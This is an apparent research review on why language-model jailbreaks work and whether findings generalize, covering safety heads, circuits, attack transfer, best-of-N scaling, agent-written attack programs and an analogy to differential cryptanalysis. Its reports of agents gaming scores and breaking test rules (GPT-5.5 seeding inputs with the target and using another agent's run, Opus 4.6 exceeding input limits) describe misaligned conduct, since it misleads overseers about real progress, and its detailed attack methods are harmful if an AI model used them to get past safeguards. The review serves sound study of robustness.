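Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for competing objectives in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two models with about seven billion parameters each. They studied attacks that place a cue to keep writing where the model treats it as the start of its own reply. They analyzed attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

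To find the important attention heads, the researchers ran the model on an ordinary harmful request and on the jailbreak. They copied one head's activity at a time from one run into the other and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They averaged the effects over 100 samples, then switched off the most influential heads one by one. They called a head a safety head if attacks succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often.

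They also made these heads' output five times as strong. The success rates of the attack on Llama were:

| Requests | Unchanged model | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 26% | 16% | 63% |
| MaliciousInstruct (100) | 58% | 16% | 92% |

The effects are large and consistent across three sets of requests. The opposite effects of the two groups are partly to be expected, because Deng and colleagues defined the groups by what happened when they switched the heads off. They also limited replies to 32 tokens, which is enough to see whether the model starts to comply but leaves little room for harmful detail.

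They turned the finding into a defense that runs the model three times for each token: unchanged, with safety heads amplified and with continuation heads amplified. If $z$ stands for the scores of the possible next tokens, the defense uses

$$z = z_{\text{unchanged}} + a\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{continuation}}) ,$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the correction. On Llama, this cut the attack's success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10%. The same calculation with randomly chosen heads left it at 53%, so the choice of heads clearly matters. On Qwen, success fell from 68% to 7%, but the share of ordinary instructions that the model followed correctly also fell, from 72.5% to 61.6%. Training a copy of the model to imitate the defended one avoided most of that loss. All of these were static tests.

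Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak arises from a conflict between the model's tendency to continue text, which comes from its original training, and its later safety training. The heads fit that description, but so might the heads behind many other behaviours, because some parts of a network usually push towards an outcome while others push away from it. A more direct test would examine the model before its safety training. If they are right, the continuation heads should already play the same role at that stage, but the safety heads should not.

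Another experiment tested whether the safety heads recognise harm or carry out refusals. The models were given a question to which the correct response was to accept if an instruction was harmful. Amplifying the heads raised the share of harmful instructions that Llama identified from 89.0% to 96.2%, but lowered Qwen's share from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the heads made Qwen refuse when it should have accepted. The heads therefore seem to do different jobs in the two models, and the term "safety head" describes an effect that can have more than one mechanism.

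### A circuit of 80,000 connections

In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) searched one of the same models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, for a circuit, which is a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. Their jailbreaks ended in strings of gibberish that an algorithm had found. They used 100 examples to find a circuit that produced the agreeable first token of the reply, and 50 others to test it.

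They then had the model choose its first token without the circuit and let the complete model write the rest. It refused 48% of the jailbreaks in a set about hacking and theft, and 80% in a more general set. As a control, they gave the complete model a random first token, and it refused 28% and 30% of the two sets, respectively. So almost any disturbance of the first token defeats some of these attacks, as one would expect if they work mainly by getting the model to begin its reply agreeably.

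The circuit therefore accounts for about 20 extra percentage points of refusals on one set and 50 on the other. The researchers count 1,592,881 connections in the network, so even a circuit of 5% contains about 80,000 of them.

Without the circuit, the model nearly always began its reply the same way, and its full replies were nonsense. Removing so many connections may have damaged the model so that it happened to produce a token that leads to refusal. Removing other circuits of the same size would have been a better control than a random token. Mehrbod and colleagues also did not test whether the model could still do normal tasks.

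### Rerouted pathways

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) also studied Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, but compared whole patterns of computation. An attribution graph represents the model's active features as points and their influence on one another as weighted arrows. The researchers made 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and a jailbreak, and compared the graphs for the two prompts in each pair.

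They calculated four measures. Only path rerouting was significantly correlated with the success of the jailbreak ($r$ = 0.46, $p$ = 0.010). For each of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph, it gives the relative change

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{jailbreak}} - A_{\text{harmless}}|}{A_{\text{harmless}}} ,$$

where $A$ is the product of the weights along the path. A path that falls from 0.10 to 0.02 has a rerouting of 0.8. The measure meant to capture the suppression of safety features had a correlation of −0.13 ($p$ = 0.50). Wagle and colleagues infer that successful jailbreaks go around the safety features and leave them active.

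Only 4 of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded, so each of these correlations depends on four cases. Testing four measures also makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. The usual correction multiplies the smallest $p$-value by four, which gives 0.04, so the result is still just significant.

Nearly all the signal came from one kind of attack, in which the prompt moves from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Wagle and colleagues count eleven such prompts, including one they had first classified differently. The four that succeeded had the four highest rerouting values. If rerouting were unrelated to success, this would happen once in 330 times. That is suggestive, but they singled out this group after seeing the results.

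The method could not distinguish the 42 successful attacks from the rest in a set of 500 new pairs whose harmless and harmful topics were unrelated. The two graphs in each pair shared almost no paths, so the measure was zero every time.

The finding about suppression is weaker still. The measure was zero for 23 of the 30 pairs, and the graphs covered only the model's early layers, whereas work on the refusal direction finds the signal in the middle layers. Harmless requests are also an unsuitable comparison because they should barely activate safety features, leaving nothing for a jailbreak to suppress relative to them. Kumar and Ahuja avoided this problem by comparing each jailbreak with a refused version of the same request.

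In each of the four successful attacks, Wagle and colleagues also switched off the three features that had become most active, but this never restored refusal. These features made up only about 15% of the newly active signal, so rerouting may still be what makes the attacks succeed. So far, though, it has only been shown to correlate with success.

### From one kind of jailbreak to another

Most of these causal accounts are deliberately narrow. The attention-head study covers attacks that trigger continuation, and Deng and colleagues leave role-play, gibberish and long conversations for later work. The circuit study covers only gibberish, and its two sets of examples use the same attack method for different goals. Three of the studies examine Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they use different attacks, so nobody can tell whether the safety heads, the circuit and the rerouted paths are parts of one mechanism.

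LOCA covers more kinds of attack, but only its method stays the same across jailbreaks. It produces a new explanation for each one, and the concepts to change can differ every time. Kumar and Ahuja chose this approach because they doubted that one explanation fits all jailbreaks. They cite studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Kirch, Field and Casper, which found that different attack strategies get past refusal in different ways.

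Researchers could test how much the mechanisms have in common by training a detector on a model's internal activity under some kinds of attack, then testing it on other kinds. If all jailbreaks weakened the same signal, the detector should work nearly as well on the new kinds. If it failed on them, it would have learned features specific to the attacks in its training data, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done with role-play. The collection assembled by Kirch and colleagues and used by Kumar and Ahuja suits this test because it contains 35 methods. Researchers would need to hold out whole methods, because a random split would put examples of every method in both the training and test sets.

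Competing objectives, as a general explanation, could hold for every model even if the mechanism differs in each. In that case, the idea would help people think of new attacks and decide what safety training should cover, but engineers couldn't use it to work out which part of the next model to change.

### Reading a model without explaining all of it

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into understandable components and describe how these produce a model's behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that the team now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in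 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey gives practical reasons. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents, including attacks by its models on other people's computer systems, where it mattered what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

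One of the team's tools, the J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. It uses a fixed linear calculation for each layer, which the researchers get by averaging many measurements of how small changes in activity affect later computation. Some of these measurements are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups the activity, calculates an average for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the result as preliminary.

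A monitor built on such tools can work without an explanation of why a refusal failed. Zou and colleagues found that in most successful jailbreaks, the model represents the request as harmful and answers it anyway. A monitor can detect that representation and raise an alarm. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

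How well these monitors work also depends on how jailbreaks work, which is unresolved. In Kumar and Ahuja's firearms example, the concept that responds to harmful requests was weaker in the jailbreak, so a monitor that relied on this concept might miss that attack. It would catch a jailbreak that left the concept's response intact and only prevented the refusal. To know how many attacks a monitor will miss, developers need to know how common each mechanism is, and an attacker who knows what the monitor measures will favour jailbreaks that hide it.

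## Which findings held on new models

A finding about failures generalizes if it holds for models, tasks or attackers that researchers had not studied when they first stated it. It can also generalize in part. For example, if attacks transferred 80% of the time in the original test, they may still sometimes transfer on every new model, but not at that rate. A pattern can hold on new models even if nobody knows what causes it.

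### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that attacks built on one image network often fool another. Researchers have since seen the same with other kinds of data, architectures and training methods, according to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). Some attacks don't transfer, including those Nakkiran designed not to and many of the small-budget attacks that Crawford and colleagues studied. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on a model's input transfer but attacks on its internal activations do not. Attacks on image classifiers still tend to transfer, though the strength of this tendency depends on the budget and on how similarly the two networks were trained.

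In 2023, Zou and colleagues used gradients from small open models such as Vicuna to find suffixes, strings of text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. They reported that the suffixes also worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a broader retest, with suffixes built on three different groups of models. The suffixes transferred inconsistently, and especially poorly to Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, whose safety training was based on preferences between answers. Suffixes built directly on such models did not reliably work on other models either.

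This is strong evidence against universal suffixes, but other attacks on language models might transfer better than strings found by an algorithm. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested attacks from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to take over 13 models with instructions hidden in emails, code and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer.

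The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they worked much more often on other weak models.

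Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that beats a robust model exploits something more fundamental about how models follow instructions. The transfer rates also fit a simpler explanation, that attacks differ in strength and models differ in robustness. An attack that beats the most robust model should then beat the rest. Rates below 100% don't rule this out, because many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

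Newer models resist old attacks much better. The same collection worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model, describes a test with 1,130 newer attacks, chosen because they transferred well between models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks do transfer between language models, but mostly from strong models to weak ones, and a high success rate on one generation is little evidence of a high rate on the next.

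### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues claimed in 2017 that training a network on attacks makes it robust to attacks within the same budget. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le e} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y)\Big] ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The inner part searches for the permitted change $d$ that raises the loss most, usually by projected gradient descent. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the images this search produces. If the search takes seven steps, training needs about eight times as much computing as usual.

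Training has to search for a new attack at every update. Suppose a linear classifier gives a colour value a weight of +2 for the correct class, so the attacker lowers that value. If training keeps reusing this attack, it can make the weight negative, and lowering the value will then raise the correct class's score. The old attack no longer works, but an attacker who raises the value will succeed. If training computes a new attack each time, the attack changes direction whenever the weight changes sign, so training can reduce the damage only by moving the weight closer to zero.

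This example also shows why robustness lowers accuracy. An attacker can shift the output by up to $e$ for each unit of weight, so a faint pattern is worth using only if its benefit exceeds the damage an attacker can do through it. Adversarial training makes the network stop using patterns that fail this test, including some that would have helped on unaltered images.

Making a network robust now reduces its accuracy on unaltered photographs less than it did in 2017. An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues examined labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR10 photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%. Mądry and colleagues' network was about 7 points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered photographs. The current leader on RobustBench is about 1 point less accurate than the ordinary one, and much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network. Its creators used far more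 training images, so more data seems to help with both kinds of accuracy. But these networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. The training objective doesn't cover changes outside the budget, such as completely recolouring a few pixels. Adversarial training also made one network much worse at recognising objects in fog. Crawford and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks with larger budgets. Up to a point, the networks resisted both attacks on useful features and attacks on the quirks of a single network. At budgets of 32/255 on CIFAR10 and 16/255 on pictures of house numbers, the attacks could change useful features enough to fool the networks.

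This finding has held up very well, within its limits. Later attacks cut the robust accuracy of many other defenses to nearly zero but hardly lowered the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured. Adversarial training has also worked on other image datasets and much larger networks. However, it has not solved the original problem. Salvatore and colleagues judge that even the best networks remain far less robust than human vision.

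### Larger and more capable models

Dziemian and colleagues examined whether more capable models are more robust by comparing 13 models' attack success rates with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Higher-scoring models resisted attacks slightly better ($r$ = −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance ($p$ = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2.

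Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted attacks better in the competition, but not consistently in browser tests. Attacks in the competition succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. When Anthropic tested the same models in a web browser with an automated attacker, attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time on Haiku and 13.8% on Sonnet. In the next generation's browser test, attacks on the models without extra safeguards succeeded 0.93% of the time on Sonnet 5, 3.70% on Opus 5 and 29.7% on the more capable Mythos 5.

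Letting a model reason in writing before it acts also has mixed effects. With Kimi K2, it lowered the success rate of transferred attacks from 35% to 30%. With Claude Opus 4.8, it lowered the rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Neither size nor reasoning reliably predicts robustness across tasks. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more, which fits these results, but nobody outside the companies can vary those methods to check.

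### Many examples in one prompt

In 2024, Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. They found that the negative log-probability of the model giving a particular harmful answer falls as a power law in the number of examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same relationship on Llama 3.1 8B, a later model.

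Language models pick up tasks from examples in a prompt, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) attributes many-shot jailbreaking to this kind of adaptation. If that is right, the weakness comes from an ability that users want, so new models probably have it too.

Yet plain harmful examples never succeeded on GPT-5.4 in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026). That test used a few examples, whereas Anil and colleagues used up to hundreds. A 0% success rate also doesn't rule out that adding examples helps the attack, because an experiment of normal size would still record no successes if the probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million. The result shows that a simple version of the attack stopped working on one model. It is still unknown whether the success rate on such models rises with the number of examples as it did in the earlier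 work.

### Many attempts at the same request

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made superficial random changes to a harmful request and tried again until the model answered or they had used 10,000 variants. This worked on 89% of 159 requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If $S(N)$ is the share of requests answered within $N$ attempts, the results roughly followed

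$$-\ln S(N) = a N^{-b} .$$

Suppose the first attempt succeeds on 5% of requests and $b$ is 0.3. Then $a$ is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00. After 1,000 attempts, $N^{-b}$ is about 0.126, so $-\ln S$ is about 0.377 and the success rate is 68.6%.

Success rises quickly on this curve, but much more slowly than it would if every request had the same 5% chance on every attempt. In that case, 100 attempts would succeed on 99.4% of requests, while the curve gives 47%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the difference by the fact that some requests are much harder than others. If a request has a chance $p$ of success on each attempt, it survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaging over requests gives

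$$1 - S(N) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big] \approx C N^{-\alpha} ,$$

provided that $p$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, $p$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the average is exactly $1/(N+1)$. After 99 attempts, 1% of requests would remain unanswered. If more requests have a chance close to zero, $\alpha$ is smaller and the failures last longer. When success is close to 100%, $-\ln S$ is almost the same as $1 - S$, so the formula agrees with the one that Hughes and colleagues found by experiment.

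Both teams made successful forecasts. Hughes and colleagues used 1,000 attempts to predict the final success rate, usually at 10,000 attempts for text, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They warn that $\alpha$ depends on the attack, the model, the judge and the set of requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the random variants had a lower success rate than another attack after one attempt but a higher one after fifteen.

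Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, usually with 100 variants of each request, but with 10,000 on two of the models. The exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Power laws fitted to the first 100 attempts mispredicted the share of requests surviving more attempts by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of up to about 2, and Biroli's by at most 1.2.

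In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's chance of success roughly follows a bell curve. Extremely resistant requests are rarer than a power law implies, so the failures disappear faster and faster. Eventually only the hardest request on the list is still unanswered, and the curve changes shape again. With 400 requests, the unanswered share after $N$ attempts becomes $(1-p)^N/400$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt at that request succeeds. This last change results from the length of the list, so it isn't evidence about the AI model.

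The main automated judge scored replies poorly. People who checked a sample from one model considered only 14% of the flagged replies to be harmful. But the exponent also rose with a stricter judge, and people agreed with 79% of that judge's flags. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which customers of a commercial service can't do. Randomly changing the prompt's characters produced a similar pattern, though. If Biroli is right, power-law forecasts will underestimate attack success at large numbers of attempts. Hughes and colleagues had already noticed that their own forecasts were too low for models with high final success rates.

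### Repeated attempts on models of 2025 and 2026

The random variants worked on OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the team reported success on 69.2% of requests after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini.

For later models, the available figures mostly concern prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if every attempt had the same independent chance as the first:

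| Model | One attempt | More attempts | With equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

In every row, success rises with more attempts but stays below the rate expected if every attempt had the same chance of success. This is what should happen if some targets are harder than others. Only Opus 4.5 has enough points to test the power law, since any two points fit one. Its first two points give an exponent of 0.45 and predict 68% success after 100 attempts, fairly close to the measured 63%. The same calculation gives 0.28 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.17 for Opus 5, so the exponent varies between models.

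Sometimes there is no rise at all. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

Attackers that revise their prompts after each reply also seem to get most of their successes early. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one such method succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, 247 of them on the first step, and concludes that extra computing brings diminishing returns. That may be true of this method, but any method would succeed on the easiest requests first, and on the older models thousands of further attempts still added many successes.

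A developer can therefore expect a persistent attacker to do better than a single test suggests, but has to measure how much better on the new model, because neither the exponent nor the exact shape of the curve has carried over reliably.

### Findings that did not last

Individual prompts often stop working when developers train against them or add a filter. Anthropic has stopped reporting its results on Agent Red Teaming, an earlier benchmark of attacks, because Claude models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. However, prompts don't stop working on a fixed schedule, and the DeepSeek jailbreak worked unchanged on a newer model.

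The supposed statistical signatures of adversarial images held up less well, since Carlini and Wagner produced adversarial images without them. An attack only has to change the model's answer without altering the image by more than a set limit. It doesn't have to produce these signatures, which described only the attacks people had tried so far.

Prompts and signatures are specific to particular attacks, so developers can train a model to refuse a known prompt, and attackers can avoid a known signature. Adversarial training and repeated attempts are procedures that researchers can rerun on each new model. Transfer depends on the similarities between models, which are considerable as long as developers use similar data and training methods.

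Some findings also lasted because they claim less. Hardly any result could refute the claim that attacks often transfer, whereas a single counterexample would refute the claim that all adversarial images share a property. The numbers in the vaguer findings, such as transfer rates and exponents, have mostly changed from model to model. The adversarial training result was easier to refute, because Mądry and colleagues published a specific figure that a better attack could have lowered to zero. Nine years later, that figure has fallen by less than two percentage points.

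## Two ways attacks can accumulate: better tools and general theory

Researchers can improve and share their procedures for attacking models, so that over time people can break more models with less effort. They may still not know why the models break, or whether a model nobody has attacked yet will break too. With a general theory, they could answer such questions before running an attack, and designers could build more resistant models.

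Better tools and general theory both produce successful attacks, so they are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to ask what researchers can say about a new system before they attack it.

### AI agents that write attack programs

*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that designed attacks on language models. The agents wrote programs that search for text that will make a model produce a chosen output, rather than writing the prompts themselves. The programs had white-box access to the models. An agent read the earlier programs and their scores, wrote a new one, ran it within a fixed computing budget, looked at the result and started again, typically about 100 times.

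The researchers gave the agents a library of 33 published methods and their results. To find out how much the library mattered, they also ran the agents with only Zou and colleagues' 2023 method.

The targets in this experiment were sequences of ten random tokens, so a program could not benefit from what a target meant. The score was a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to produce the target. If $x$ is the text the program found and $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ are the target's tokens, the loss is

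$$L = -\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \ln p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) .$$

*Claudini* gives the formula as a sum without the factor of 1/10, but the reported numbers fit an average. Programs that failed completely scored about 12, and guessing blindly among the roughly 150,000 tokens that the model can choose from gives ln 150,000, or about 11.9 per token. A loss of $L$ therefore corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$ for each correct token. These are the best losses, with that probability in brackets:

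| Agent | One earlier method | All 33 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 (12%) | 0.12 (89%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 (0.2%) | 1.06 (35%) |

For a target with exactly the average loss, Opus 4.6's best program gave the model about a 30% chance of producing all ten tokens in order. Without the library, the chance was about 1 in 1.6 billion.

These losses are for the targets the agents practised on. On new targets, the same programs from the library runs scored 0.26 for Opus 4.6 and 2.10 for GPT-5.5. The comparison also seems to use only one run per setting.

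The runs with one method weren't fully cut off from earlier work. The agents had internet access, and Opus 4.6 used it to find another published method. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the method it had, but it also found another agent's run on the same computers and tried to build on that agent's programs. The researchers then stopped GPT-5.5 and returned its run to an earlier point. The gap in the table may therefore understate how much the agents depended on other people's work.

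### Recombining old methods

The best of the 33 methods scored 3.78 with its original settings and 1.70 after automatic tuning. Opus 4.6 scored between these two figures when it started from only one method, but far better than either when it had the library, so the agent did improve on the existing methods.

The agents mostly combined parts of existing methods and adjusted their settings. Opus 4.6's best program, for example, came from a group of 46 variants that differed only in their settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers suspect their set-up was partly responsible, because an agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a person could inspect an attack partway through.

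The improved programs also worked on models the agents had not used. The best programs developed with random targets on Qwen, Llama 2 and Gemma models succeeded on all 50 test instructions against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best tuned older method succeeded on 82%. The programs searched for new attack text using Meta-SecAlign-70B's own gradients, so only the search method carried over. This differs from attack transfer, in which the same text works on a second model.

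This is real progress in breaking models. Rando and colleagues had judged gradient-based searches on language models to be close to random search, and these programs do much better. But they do not explain why gibberish strings work on a model. In another experiment, two separate runs against a safety filter produced very different programs that succeeded about equally often, on 75% and 80% of new requests, so the design of a successful program reveals little about the filter. On the random targets, however, agents running on Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same main idea. Working out why that kind of search does so well might reveal something about the models, though the researchers suspect that it is just an idea such agents easily get stuck on.

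Agents can use an exact score to improve attacks without supervision, but they can also raise the score without making the attacks better. GPT-5.5 found that the target fit inside the input, so it started its searches from inputs that already contained the target. The resulting program had the lowest loss of any on the random targets, 0.09, but worked worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned older methods. In the run against the safety filter, Opus 4.6 eventually broke the rules of the test, for example by using longer inputs than allowed. Its practice score improved a lot, but its results on new requests did not.

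Other researchers have already built on this work. *Heads of Security* (2026) proposes a defense against prompt injection and describes attacking it with the same kind of loop, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent. The agent could read the model's parameters and all earlier results, but it could not change the computing budget or the test for success, and it never saw the final test cases. The successful attack was derived from a program that Kimi K2.6 had written for the earlier project.

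Better tools do not guarantee success against every model. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that three standard prompt injections succeeded at most 5.0% of the time on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers adapted attacks by hand to each scenario, success rates rose slightly on all three models, to between 2.1% and 5.6%. These attackers didn't have the models' parameters, which the Claudini programs require.

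### Agents that attack image defenses

Earlier agents benefited much less from published work. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code of 51 defenses of image classifiers and asked them to alter 1,000 images for each. An agent broke a defense if it reduced the defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. In the March 2025 version, the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51.

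The agents worked through four steps, and the numbers show where this one got stuck:

1. It got 31 defenses to run in a form that an attack could use.
2. It obtained a gradient for 22 of them.
3. It made a simple one-step attack work on 13.
4. It made a full attack with many steps work on 11.

Some of these failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses that used an old version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version did not have. The best agent broke 11 of the other 35, or 31%. Another agent broke 75% of 24 defenses that had been rewritten as tidy exercises for students.

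But when a defense masked its gradient, the agent never found the right fix, although Athalye and colleagues had published general remedies seven years earlier. Carlini and colleagues also gave agents the paper that described how to break the defense they were attacking, but this did not significantly improve the success rate.

The benchmark's published version, from July 2025, has higher scores. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and that several agents together broke 37%. On the student exercises, Opus 4 broke 79% and the combined agents 87%. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

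The Claudini agents probably benefited more from earlier work than the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* because they ran on newer models and received it as runnable code with directly comparable scores. The *AutoAdvExBench* agents had to turn a written description into an attack on somebody else's untidy code. To separate the two causes, researchers could give a recent agent only the papers behind the 33 methods and see how much of the improvement remains.

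### How differential cryptanalysis works

Cryptographers went further and turned a type of attack into a theory for designing better ciphers. A block cipher scrambles a message of fixed length using a secret key. DES, which IBM developed and the United States adopted as a standard in 1977, scrambles 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It does this in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the message with part of the key, replaces small groups of bits using eight fixed tables called S-boxes, and rearranges the result.

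Following a single message through the rounds is hopeless for an attacker because the unknown key affects every step. Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following the difference between two messages. DES combines the message with the key by an operation called XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. If $a$ and $b$ are two pieces of message and $k$ is the key, then

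$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b .$$

For example, 1011 and 0110 differ by 1101. Adding the key 1100 turns them into 0111 and 1010, which still differ by 1101. The attacker knows this difference without knowing the key.

The S-boxes make the next difference uncertain, but not completely unpredictable. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example in which one input difference leads to the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur for only 2 pairs. The attacker uses such biases as follows:

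1. Find a sequence of differences, one for each round, that is unusually likely. This sequence is called a differential trail.
2. Get the machine that holds the key to encrypt many pairs of messages with the trail's starting difference.
3. Keep the pairs whose encrypted versions differ in the way the trail predicts.
4. Work out which key bits would produce these results.

An S-box is active if its two inputs differ. Only active S-boxes make the trail less likely, because identical inputs always give identical outputs. To a good approximation, the trail's probability is the product of the probabilities at its active S-boxes.

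### From one attack to many ciphers

*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) used the method to attack all 16 rounds of DES. The attack needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages, while trying every key would take up to 2^56 encryptions. Getting the target to encrypt 140 trillion messages was impractical, but the method broke an eight-round version of DES in two minutes on a personal computer.

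The method also worked on versions of five other ciphers and on two hash functions, which turn long messages into short fingerprints. Biham and Shamir wrote that designers of ciphers after DES had until then relied on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments". They also changed parts of DES, such as the contents and order of its S-boxes, and calculated how much easier the attack became. Almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker.

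This work does well on the four tests of an explanation. Cryptographers could predict how many messages an attack would need, change a component and see the attack get easier, apply the same reasoning to other ciphers, and say in advance which designs would fail.

IBM's designers had actually known about the attack since 1974. Coppersmith, who was one of them, writes that they kept it secret after talking to the National Security Agency, because it worked against many ciphers. They had designed the S-boxes so that no input difference leads to the same output difference in more than a quarter of cases. A trail with $n$ active S-boxes therefore has a probability of at most about

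$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^n .$$

Other design rules ensured that a trail had at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round on average. Over the 12 rounds that an improved attack had to cover, a trail therefore had at least about 19 active S-boxes and a probability of at most about 2^−38, or 1 in 275 billion. This was already a theory of defense, but it wasn't available to the public for almost two decades.

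### The bound for AES

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed the cipher that became AES, the successor to DES, to resist this class of attack. AES arranges a 128-bit message as 16 bytes in a four-by-four grid. Each round replaces every byte using an S-box, moves the four bytes of each column into four different columns, mixes the bytes within each column, and adds part of the key.

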